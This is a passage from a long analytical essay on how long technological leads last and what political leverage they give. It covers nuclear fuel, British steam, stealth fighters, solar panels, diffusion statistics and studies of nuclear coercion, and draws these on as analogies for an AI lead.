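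The American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. This takes an enormous amount of power, and the United States had plenty of cheap power. Urenco and the Soviet Union instead used centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. A centrifuge plant needs about a fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment, so the price of electricity hardly matters to its owner. The United States worked on centrifuges too, but dropped them in 1985 in favour of lasers, and then gave up on the lasers. It closed its last diffusion plant in 2013. Abundant energy can stop being an advantage when a rival finds a way to do the same work with less of it, and this could happen in computing as well.

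By then the Americans were buying a lot of their fuel from Russia. Timbie (2004), a State Department adviser, describes how this started in *Energy from Bombs*. In the last months of the Soviet Union, its atomic ministry sold uranium in the United States for up to 70 percent less than American uranium, and its share of the market rose from nothing to more than 15 percent. American producers and the enrichment workers' union asked for an investigation. In June 1992 the Commerce Department required importers to deposit 116 percent of the value of each shipment, which in practice stopped the trade.

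Another part of the government wanted the opposite, because it feared that some of the hundreds of tons of highly enriched uranium from Russia's surplus weapons would end up with terrorists or hostile states. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tons of it over 20 years, diluted for use as fuel in power stations. The American enrichment plants would produce less, and the price of the Russian uranium would reflect what they saved, mostly on electricity.

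Timbie shows how even a small industry could disrupt a clearly valuable deal. American uranium mining had fewer than 1,200 workers and met less than a tenth of the country's needs. Because of the restrictions the industry had won, Russia received prompt payment for the enrichment but not for the natural uranium in the fuel, which was about a third of the value. The problem lasted until the late 1990s, and settling it took an act of Congress with a rising quota. The deal then worked well. By 2004, fuel from old Russian weapons supplied 45 percent of the American market for reactor fuel and generated a tenth of the country's electricity.

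The deliveries ended in 2013, but ordinary Russian enrichment replaced part of them and still met about a quarter of American demand in 2023. In May 2024, more than two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden signed a ban on Russian enriched uranium. It took effect that August, but the Energy Department can issue waivers until the end of 2027 for companies that have no other source. Russia then restricted exports to the United States. The United States had once sold nearly all the enriched uranium used in power stations outside the communist world, but by 2024 it could not stop buying from Russia immediately.

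### Who builds reactors now

According to a January 2025 report by the International Energy Agency, construction had started on 52 reactors worldwide since 2017, 25 of Chinese design and 23 of Russian design. In mid-2025 companies were building about 60 reactors, roughly half of them in China. Russia was the largest exporter by far, with about 20 under construction in countries such as Egypt, Turkey, India and Bangladesh. It often lends buyers much of the money and supplies the fuel, so they depend on it for decades. China has so far built almost all of its reactors at home and exported mainly to Pakistan.

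Chinese builders usually need five to seven years per reactor. The two most recent American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, each took about ten years and together cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The French reactor at Flamanville took 17 years. Vogtle 3 and 4 use an American design, the Westinghouse AP1000, but China finished the first one in 2018. Westinghouse had agreed to transfer the technology as part of its sale to China, and Chinese companies now build their own version.

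Part of the explanation is that American companies stopped building. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, costs rose, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. No one started a new reactor in the United States between the late 1970s and 2013, and by then most of the people who knew how to manage such a project had retired. China gained experience by building one reactor after another. If the advantages of learning by doing are as large as first-mover theory suggests, a country can lose them without any theft if it stops building for a generation.

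### British coal and steam

The steam engine is the closest precedent for step 3 of the argument, the loop between energy and industry. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned coal to pump water out of coal mines. Miners could then dig deeper and produce more coal, which made it cheaper to run more engines. Steam locomotives later carried the coal to customers far from the mines. But the loop was slow. British coal output rose from about 15 million tons in 1800 to 287 million in 1913, doubling about every 26 years.

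Steam still gave Britain a very large lead. The historian Paul Kennedy writes in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that in 1860 Britain mined about half the world's coal and made about half its iron. It used five times as much energy from modern fuels as the United States or Prussia, and 155 times as much as Russia.

Parliament had tried to keep the underlying skills in Britain. A 1718 law punished anyone who recruited British craftsmen to work abroad, and craftsmen who refused to return could lose their property and their rights as subjects. Later laws banned the export of textile machines and many metalworking tools. Steam engines were less restricted, and Boulton and Watt sold some to France around 1780.

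Many skilled workers and machines left Britain despite the bans. Samuel Slater, who had managed cotton-spinning machinery in Derbyshire, left for America in 1789 without telling anyone his trade and rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his sons founded one of Europe's largest engineering works there. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces in separate crates, knowing that few customs officers could tell loom parts from ordinary hardware. British manufacturers disagreed about the bans. Cotton mill owners wanted to keep good machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers complained that they were losing orders to foreigners. Parliament allowed craftsmen to emigrate in 1824, started licensing more machinery exports in 1825 and repealed the remaining bans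 in 1843.

The laws may have gained Britain some time. Slater's mill opened about 20 years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine it was based on. But much of that delay probably had other causes, since the United States fought a long war of independence in those years and had plenty of farmland to occupy its people.

Britain kept its overall lead long after it lost control of the machines. In a 1982 article, the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing. His figures are rough, especially for China, where most manufacturing was done by hand, but historians generally accept the overall pattern.

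| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 20 | 23 | 19 | 14 |
| United States | 2 | 7 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| China | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 4 |

On these figures, Britain was the world's largest manufacturer for only about 30 or 40 years, but it led in manufacturing per person from the late eighteenth century until shortly before the First World War. Americans took about 20 years to copy a leading British machine and about a century to outproduce Britain.

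How much political power this gave Britain depended on the opponent. In the First Opium War (1839–42), steamships such as the *Nemesis* towed British warships up Chinese rivers against wind and current. China had to hand over Hong Kong and open five ports to British trade, even though it still had a much larger share of world manufacturing than Britain. In 1864, when Britain's lead was near its height, Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark over two duchies. The British government had suggested that the Danes would not have to fight alone. But its army was small and France wouldn't help, so it stayed out of the land war despite its fivefold lead in energy over Prussia.

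Britain lost its lead mainly because larger countries also had coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that British coal would become more expensive as the mines got deeper, and that the United States had far more of it. By 1913 the United States had twice Britain's population and mined over 500 million tons of coal a year. Better laws against smuggling could hardly have prevented that. Ding argues that leadership depends on how widely a country spreads its technology, which the United States also did well. British investors helped by financing many American railways.

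### Why stealth fighters are hard to copy

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think cases like Slater's mill have misled people about modern weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they accept that Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness was real around 1900 but argue that the growing complexity of weapons has since removed most of it. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

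Any part of a machine can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. A machine with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

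This makes imitation harder in two ways. First, an imitator needs factories, laboratories and skills already close to the leader's, which Gilli and Gilli call "absorptive capacity". Civilian industry no longer supplies them. Carmakers could switch to aircraft engines in the First World War, but no carmaker has the tools for a modern jet engine. Second, an imitator needs tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully write down. When lone inventors made new weapons, a spy or an emigrant could take most of this knowledge abroad. But more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and none of them has more than a small part of the knowledge behind it.

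Even the original maker of a material can lose the knowledge needed to produce it. In the 1980s, the United States made a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it later needed more, few records and almost none of the old staff remained. Making the material again took about ten years and cost more than $90 million.

### The Dreadnought and the J-20

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that was faster than earlier ones and had two to three times their firepower. Germany had little more than a decade of experience with modern warships. Its naval chief, Admiral Tirpitz, disliked expensive ships and had discouraged work on the turbines and long-range guns it now needed. Germany still built comparable ships in only three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German and British shells hit their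 targets at similar rates, 2.3 percent and 2.45 percent.

China has had more trouble matching the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China started in the late 1990s with far more help than Germany had. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from American military servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreckage of an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. China also bought Russian fighters and worked with Western aerospace companies. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in several respects. It was easier to detect from the side and rear, and its engines were too weak to keep it above the speed of sound efficiently.

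Engines were the worst problem for China's fighter jets. China spent about $22 billion on military engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine meant for the J-20 fighter exploded on a test stand in 2015. Three years later, engineers had reportedly still not found the cause. At one point, the engines in one Chinese copy of a Russian fighter needed an overhaul after 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the original.

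The history of the jet engine supports their argument. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell several dozen jet engines to the Soviet Union, which copied one of them for the MiG-15 and flew the aircraft at the end of 1947. Three years later, Soviet-built MiG-15s were fighting American aircraft over Korea. In 1975 Rolls-Royce sold China a licence for the Spey, a much more complicated engine, and China couldn't make it entirely from Chinese-made parts until the early 2000s. In *Powering Proliferation*, a CSIS paper on the engine market, Holderness says China's long effort to build its own military engines has had "mixed success".

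Some of the other evidence is weaker. Gilli and Gilli say that copying saved China only 14 to 20 percent per aircraft, but the prices they cite ($100 to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) give a saving of 16 to 30 percent. They also point out that the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production just six years after stopping it. Much of that would have paid for new tools and suppliers, which restarting any closed production line requires, so the $10 billion doesn't measure how much knowledge had been lost.

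### Objections, and what China has done since

The *Dreadnought* may be the wrong comparison. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that the ship combined existing technologies, and that Japan and the United States had thought of the idea before Britain built it. Stealth required new research. Precision-guided missiles would be a fairer modern equivalent, since they also combine existing technologies, and China has mastered them much better than stealth. This objection doesn't refute the theory, because missiles have fewer parts than fighters, but it does limit it. Complexity varies between weapons of the same period, so one can't conclude that all modern weapons are hard to copy.

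The Diplomat also thinks Gilli and Gilli neglect trade and law. Export controls, as well as complexity, may have held China back, and a legal sale with training may teach a buyer more than a stolen file. The Soviet submarine programme supports this. Spies had told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet machine tools weren't precise enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable tools from companies in Japan and Norway.

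A rival that can destroy a weapon cheaply may not need to copy it. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) objected that an anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars and an American aircraft carrier $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that China was building carriers and fighters too, so it evidently didn't think missiles were enough. His answer is reasonable for a country that wants to operate far from home, but one that only wants to keep an enemy away can manage with much less.

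In the same interview he said that predictions of drone wars now looked "surreal" and that debate about them had almost disappeared. A year later Azerbaijan used drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour in Nagorno-Karabakh, and since 2022 both sides in Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers. He and his brother were right that advanced drones are hard to build, but they underestimated how much armies could do with simple ones.

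China has also made considerable progress since 2019. In 2011 even its best older fighters needed imported Russian engines, according to National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal*. Gilli and Gilli's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) listed stealth, engines and software as areas where China lagged. ISIC Japan's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reported that new J-20s seemed to have Chinese engines about as good as the Russian ones, though still too weak for such a heavy aircraft. It rated the J-20's radar as comparable to the F-22's. Photographs from 2023 appear to show a J-20 flying with the more powerful engine that had caused so much trouble. Nobody outside China has reliable figures on that engine's performance or lifespan.

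Numbers may matter more now. The United States stopped producing F-22s after 187 operational aircraft. China has more than 300 J-20s and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to National Security Journal's *The J-20 "Mighty Dragon"*, a popular article that gives no good source for the projection. The United States and its allies have over a thousand F-35s, so China hasn't overtaken them in stealth aircraft. But China put a stealth fighter into service 12 years after the United States did, and was making it in large numbers a few years later. Stealth was very useful to the United States against Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999. No one knows whether it would be decisive against China, since the two countries have never fought each other with these aircraft.

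In AI, complexity should protect chip factories much better than finished models, because a thief can run a stolen model without knowing how to make one. The thief would need the developer's know-how only to build the next model.

### Solar panels

Scientists at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned about 6 percent of the light that hit it into electricity, and it was so expensive that for years it was used almost only on satellites. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government paid for research and bought panels to help manufacturers get started, and American companies made most of the world's supply. In the 1980s oil became cheap again and the Reagan administration cut this funding. The German company Siemens eventually bought ARCO Solar, the largest American manufacturer.

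Japan had begun its own programme in 1974 and kept it going. Its electronics companies put small cells into pocket calculators, which gave them something to sell while solar power was still too expensive for houses. From 1994 the government subsidised panels on roofs. Japan overtook the United States in 1999 and was making about half of the world's cells a few years later.

Germany mainly provided the solar industry with customers. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and demand grew so fast that manufacturers everywhere expanded. The German company Q-Cells was briefly the world's largest cell maker, but Germany never had a clear lead in production. German companies also made much of the best equipment for solar factories, and they sold it to anyone who could pay.

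Many of the buyers were Chinese. Shi Zhengrong, who had studied in Australia under a leading solar researcher, founded Suntech in 2001 with help from the city of Wuxi. Other Chinese companies followed, using cheap loans and imported production lines, and sold most of their panels to Europe. By about 2008 China was the largest producer. Gregory Nemet tells this story in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) and concludes that no country could have made solar energy cheap alone.

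Making a panel has four main stages. Manufacturers purify silicon into polysilicon, cut it into thin wafers, turn the wafers into cells, and connect the cells in a module, the finished panel. The IEA published these Chinese shares of manufacturing capacity for 2021:

| Stage | China's share in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 79% |
| Wafers | 97% |
| Cells | 85% |
| Modules | 75% |

China's position has strengthened since then. By 2023 it produced over 90 percent of the world's polysilicon and cells, nearly all the wafers and about 85 percent of the modules.

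China has now led in solar panels for longer than Japan did, although the know-how isn't especially hard to get. In 2022 the IEA estimated that manufacturing costs in China were 10 percent lower than in India, 20 percent lower than in the United States and 35 percent lower than in Europe. The learning curve would predict a much larger gap if the know-how stayed with the leader. If costs fall 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles, a leader that has made 32 times as many panels as its rival is five doublings ahead, and its costs should be a third of the rival's (0.8⁵ = 0.33). But an American factory can buy much the same machines and hire people who have worked in the industry. China's lead depends more on its closely grouped suppliers, cheap electricity and loans, and huge factories, and on the years of losses competitors would face while catching up.

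Solar panel makers have profited less than one might expect. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013, a year after Q-Cells, and in 2024 the largest Chinese manufacturers lost billions of dollars because they had built far more factories than the world needed. Most of the benefit went to whoever bought the panels, in China and abroad. China can generate more electricity cheaply, but so can any importer. China also has less leverage than a supplier of gas or reactor fuel. If it stopped exporting panels, other countries would build solar farms more slowly, but the panels they already had would keep working for decades.

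### What separated long leads from short ones

| Lead | How long until a rival matched it | What the leader gained | Why it lasted or ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors and enrichment | About 15 to 20 years | Exports, and influence over customers' nuclear programmes | The US licensed the designs, turned away fuel customers and then stopped building |
| British coal and steam | About 20 years for a leading machine, a century for total output | Wealth, and power over countries without industry | Skills and cheap coal kept it going until larger countries with more coal caught up |
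| American stealth fighters | 12 years for a comparable type in service, longer for the engines | Control of the air against weaker states | Complexity and secrecy slowed China, but the US ended F-22 production early |
| Solar panels | 45 years for the US, under 10 for Japan, no rival yet for China | Cheap panels, exports and low profits | Leadership went to whichever country was expanding production fastest |

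The dates when rivals caught up depend on what counts as a match. By a strict standard, the J-20 might still not match the F-22. The United States led in solar cells for 45 years largely because almost nobody else wanted to make them.

Continued production seems to matter most for keeping a lead. The United States fell behind in reactors after it stopped building them and in solar panels after it lost interest, while China overtook others in both by building many of them. Secrecy alone helped much less, except in stealth aircraft, where an imitator needed so much experience that stolen designs were of limited use. The United States' refusal to export the F-22, even to close allies such as Japan, also helped. The other leaders sold their products, machines or licences, and each sale made it easier for someone else to start.

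Size mattered too. Britain could stay ahead of Belgium, which copied its machines very early, but not of the larger United States. A leader that is smaller than its rival needs its technological advantage to keep growing, because it will fall behind once the rival is nearly as productive. This is a problem for an American lead over China, which has four times as many people and already has more factories. China's larger population would matter less if robots did the work.

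Political influence ended sooner than the technological lead behind it. Control of reactor fuel gave the United States influence over South Korea when there were few other suppliers, but not over India when France was willing to sell. Steamships helped Britain against China, which had none, but its factories gave it little advantage over Prussia.

These four cases can't show how often leads last, because they are all famous. Suppose that states gain 100 technological leads in a century, and only 10 last for decades. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and about 9 of the other 90, a reader will find 17 leads and conclude that nearly half of all leads last, when only a tenth do. The bias could also go the other way if historians prefer stories about leaders who fell behind. Estimating how often leads last requires data on many technologies and countries, including those historians haven't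 written about.

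## Statistics on how fast technologies spread and what superiority buys

Economists and political scientists have collected data on hundreds of cases, most of them little known. The economists measured how long new technologies took to reach other countries and how widely each country then used them, which is evidence on whether leads last. To the question of whether a lead gives a state power over others, the political scientists contributed counts of how often stronger states got what they demanded.

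### How long a new technology takes to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, including railways, electricity and personal computers, in 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies spread faster than older ones. According to the paper, differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

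The economists estimated when each country had started using a technology by fitting a model to data on its use over time, rather than by looking up the date of first use. The average adoption lag therefore depends somewhat on the model. Comin and Hobijn put it at 47 years in a 2008 draft.

A leading state can't expect its lead to last 45 years. That figure is measured from the date of invention, and even the inventor's own country may take years to adopt the technology. It is also an average over many small, poor countries that weren't competing with anyone. A state that fears a rival's weapons will spend far more on catching up than a state that wants better telephones.

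The leader can also help its followers adopt technology faster. In *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth*, Comin and Hobijn found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the Second World War had also begun to adopt new technologies faster. The United States gave many of them money and technical help because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. An AI leader with allies would also have to decide whether to help them adopt the technology.

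### Owning a technology and using it widely

A country can get a technology early and still make little use of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, separates when a technology arrives from how much it is used, covering 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that a technology's use follows a similar curve everywhere, but countries can differ in how late the curve starts (the adoption lag) and how high it runs (the intensity of use).

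Suppose the leader's farmers start buying tractors in year 0. One follower starts 20 years later but then does exactly what the leader did. Another starts when the leader does but always uses a quarter as many. The table gives tractors per thousand farm workers.

| Year | Leader | Follower that starts late | Follower with low use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 80 | 25 |
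| 80 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

The follower that starts late eventually catches up, while the leader stays four times ahead of the follower that uses the technology less intensively. The economists use this difference to identify the cause of a gap. A gap that shrinks as the technology matures suggests a late start, and a constant percentage gap suggests less intensive use.

Comin and Mestieri found that over the last two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how soon they adopt new technologies but widened in how intensively they use them. New technologies now reach poor countries quickly, but companies and households there use them much less. Differences in adoption lags explain a good part of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and differences in use explain more of the divergence in the twentieth.

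This fits Ding's view that the country that spreads a technology most widely gains the most from it. The time before others get a new technology has been shrinking, which makes it harder for a state to remain the only one with advanced AI. But a state could keep a large ratio lead in output if its companies and government used AI much more than a rival's did. For example, two countries could get the same model on the same day, making the adoption lag zero, but one could have enough chips and electricity to run six times as many copies. An army also has to reorganise before it can use AI widely, which is the organisational half of Horowitz's theory.

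The data are less informative about the United States and China. The model gives each country a fixed intensity of use for each technology, so it doesn't capture a country that starts slowly and then uses the technology more than any other, as China did with solar panels. The averages also mostly compare rich countries with poor ones, whereas a serious rival has the money and engineers that poor countries lack.

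Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito combined the delay and the intensity of use into one number. According to *Technology Lags* (2009), a blog post on their article, they calculated for ten technologies in 185 countries how many years earlier the United States had used the technology as intensively as the country did at the time of the study. For AI, this time lead in use would be the number of years until a rival runs as much AI per person as the leader does now, which could be much longer than the months the rival needs to build a similar model.

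### Races between rival powers

Great powers have caught up with each other much more quickly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when different states acquired technologies such as atomic bombs, satellites and long-range missiles, to indicate how far ahead a leader usually is. The table shows the intervals between the American and Soviet dates. It uses first successful tests or flights, except in the last row, which uses the years the missiles entered service.

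| Technology | First | Second | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | Less than 1 |
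| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 60 |

Small changes in definition change these numbers a lot. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin, but the gap is shorter if the first American spaceflight, which was suborbital, counts. Definitions can also change which country came first. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile, but by some counts the United States had one ready for war first.

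Bostrom wanted to compare such gaps with how long it might take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that takes a few weeks, a leader four months ahead will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes ten years, several states will be going through it at once.

The gaps don't show how far a leader would be ahead of a rival that started late or had little money, because both states in every row were already spending enormous sums. Other states took much longer. Britain first tested an atomic bomb seven years after the United States, and China first launched a person into space 42 years after Gagarin's flight.

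### Do threats work better with nuclear weapons?

There are no data on how states with superior AI fare in disputes, so the nearest evidence is on nuclear weapons. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that compellence is most likely to work when a state could seize what it wants by force and would suffer little for doing so. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they can destroy a disputed city but can't occupy it, and using one over a border dispute would outrage the rest of the world.

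They tested this on 210 threats between 1918 and 2001. In each, at least one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat succeeded only if the target met all the demands and the challenger didn't have to use force. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their later book on the same data, gives these success rates:

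| Comparison | With nuclear weapons or a monopoly | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target doesn't | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Challenger has them, target doesn't, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

The adjusted figures account for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces, earlier conflicts between the two states and whether the challenger moved troops to show that it was serious. After adjustment, the difference between nuclear and other challengers could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that nuclear weapons make threats fail. If each pair is treated as independent, the raw difference of 12 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That range includes a tiny benefit from having nuclear weapons but not a large one, unless the comparison itself is misleading.

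The size of the arsenal made no difference either. Sechser and Fuhrmann got similar results when they counted warheads, compared the two sides' totals and used looser definitions of success. Nuclear states also didn't take more risks. They mobilised or displayed their forces in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for other states.

The failures include demands that the target could easily have met. In 1968 North Korea refused to release the captured American ship *Pueblo*, and in 1979 Iran refused to release the American embassy staff. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The successes come from only seven crises, and only two of those, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied nuclear threat. In one of the other five, in 1994, Haiti's military rulers gave up power to an American force that was about to invade, which is the kind of threat the theory expects to work.

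### Kroenig's 52 cases

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. He examined crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In his theory, a crisis is a contest in which each side runs a growing risk of nuclear war until one gives in. A state that would suffer less in such a war can bear more risk, so it holds out longer.

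The two studies counted different things. Kroenig used a general list of international crises, in which a state "wins" if it achieves its goals, whether or not it threatened anyone. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of the crises on this list involved no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The list records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither had demanded anything of the other.

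Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), three researchers at Harvard, then re-examined Kroenig's data in a May 2013 draft, *Survivability not Superiority*. They start with the number of cases. The 52 rows represent only 26 pairs of states, each counted once from either side. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the row for the Soviet defeat adds no new information. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but because of an error his software sorted the rows into 17 groups instead of 26.

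This affects the p-value, the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if superiority made no difference. Kroenig's data gave a p-value of 0.003. Fixing the grouping raised it to 0.039, and a further correction for the small number of cases raised it to 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05. The last increase is small, and on Kroenig's own coding the data still lean towards superiority. The correction turns a strong result into a weak one, but it doesn't show that superiority has no effect.

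Higgins and colleagues also dispute how Kroenig classified several cases:

- They would remove France in 1961, because it had tested a bomb but had no arsenal yet, and Israel in the 1967 war, because the CIA thought it had no nuclear weapons at the time. They would also remove the Congo rescue.
- They would treat neither India nor Pakistan as superior in 1999 and 2001, because estimates of the two arsenals overlap.
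- They would change three outcomes. The Korean crisis of 1950 would become a Soviet victory, and the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union and the 1995 Taiwan Strait crisis would become draws.

They then asked how sure one has to be of these changes before Kroenig's result disappears. They ran the analysis hundreds of times, each time including each change with a set probability. Even when that probability was only 5 percent, the result was not statistically significant at the looser 0.10 level. Some of the changes are debatable, but a finding this fragile is weak evidence.

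Another of their objections is more relevant to AI. In all but two of Kroenig's rows, the state with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces, and in many of those rows that state was the United States. If the side with more warheads did win more often, its ships, money and allies might explain that just as well. A state with superior AI would probably also be rich and well armed, so historians could have the same trouble working out what its AI had added.

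One factor, an assured second-strike capability, stayed linked to success in nearly all their tests. A state has this capability when enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. The finding agrees with the earlier example of the state with 50 hidden warheads, and with Charles Glaser's criticism of Kroenig's later book in a published H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. Kroenig thinks a superior state can tell its enemy that the enemy would lose more people in a war. Glaser doubts that this helps much when both countries would be destroyed. But Higgins and colleagues admit that 26 pairs of states are also too few to establish that second-strike capability wins crises.

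Advocates of superiority also rely on individual crises. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines four that they often cite, including the Cuban crisis, and argues that advocates have neglected documents or read them selectively. Disputes over what happened in individual crises make the coding problem worse, because the statistics depend on how each crisis is judged.

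### How selection can hide the value of strength

Success rates can mislead even when everyone agrees on what happened. States choose when to make threats and when to give in, so the threats researchers observe aren't a random sample of disputes.

Suppose a strong state and a weak state each want 100 islands that belong to 100 different neighbours. The strong state is so obviously superior that 75 neighbours hand over their islands as soon as they learn it wants them. It threatens the other 25, who care so much about their islands that only 5 give in. Nobody fears the weak state in advance, so it has to threaten all 100 neighbours, and 32 give in.

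| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Islands gained without a threat | 75 | 0 |
| Threats made | 25 | 100 |
| Threats that succeeded | 5 (20%) | 32 (32%) |
| Total islands gained | 80 | 32 |

The success rates are the same as in the real data, but here the strong state gains two and a half times as many islands. A researcher who looked only at the threats would conclude that strength was useless.

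Strong states may also demand more. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of getting one island if it asks for one, and a 40 percent chance of getting three if it asks for three. Asking for three fails more often but gains more on average, 1.2 islands instead of 0.9.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this in three ways. They read through the failed threats and found that many were over minor matters. They also compared demands and found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, against 72 percent of other states' demands. By this rough measure, nuclear states don't seem to demand more. Finally, they used a statistical model that estimates both when states make threats and whether the threats succeed, and nuclear weapons still didn't help.

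These checks make it less likely that selection explains the result, but they can't rule it out. Only the third deals with concessions made before any threat, such as an island that its owner quietly gave up. No data set records these concessions, so the model has to infer them from the kinds of states that do make threats.

### Downes and Glaser: ten nuclear threats

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) build selection into their theory and distinguish two ways a nuclear threat can arise. In one, both sides know from the start that the dispute might become nuclear. Weaker or less determined states drop out early, so those that remain are evenly matched, and nobody can predict the winner from the size of the arsenals. The outcome then depends on how convincingly each side shows its determination during the crisis.

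In the other case, the nuclear threat is a surprise. The target entered the dispute without taking nuclear weapons into account, so it has not yet had a chance to back out because of them. A large nuclear advantage should help the threatening state here, because it is new information to the target.

They also object that most of the data in the older studies don't concern nuclear threats at all. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a January 2024 draft of the article, count only 6 nuclear threats among the roughly 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. In the others, a state that happened to own nuclear weapons threatened to use ordinary forces. Their own list has ten nuclear threats since 1945:

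| Year | Threat by | Target | Demand | Kind | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | US | Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | US, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Expected | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | US, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Expected | No |
| 1962 | US | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
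| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks (first threat) | Expected | No |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks (second threat) | Expected | Yes |
| 1969 | US | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Expected | No |
| 1973 | US | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | Expected | No |

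Three successes in ten is 30 percent, almost the same rate as for ordinary threats by states without nuclear weapons. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent. The list also can't confirm the theory about surprise, since only one of the three pure surprises succeeded. That success came in 1945, when the United States had already destroyed one city with an atomic bomb and Japan was already losing the war. The Berlin blockade of 1948 isn't on the list because Downes and Glaser classify the American threat as deterrence.

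The 1969 border conflict between the Soviet Union and China shows how much these statistics depend on researchers' judgement. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear plants. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real attack. China then returned to the talks, but its soldiers stayed on the disputed island. Kroenig counted the crisis as a Soviet victory, although it was listed as a stalemate in the crisis data he used. Sechser and Fuhrmann count two failed Soviet threats, while Downes and Glaser count one failure and one success.

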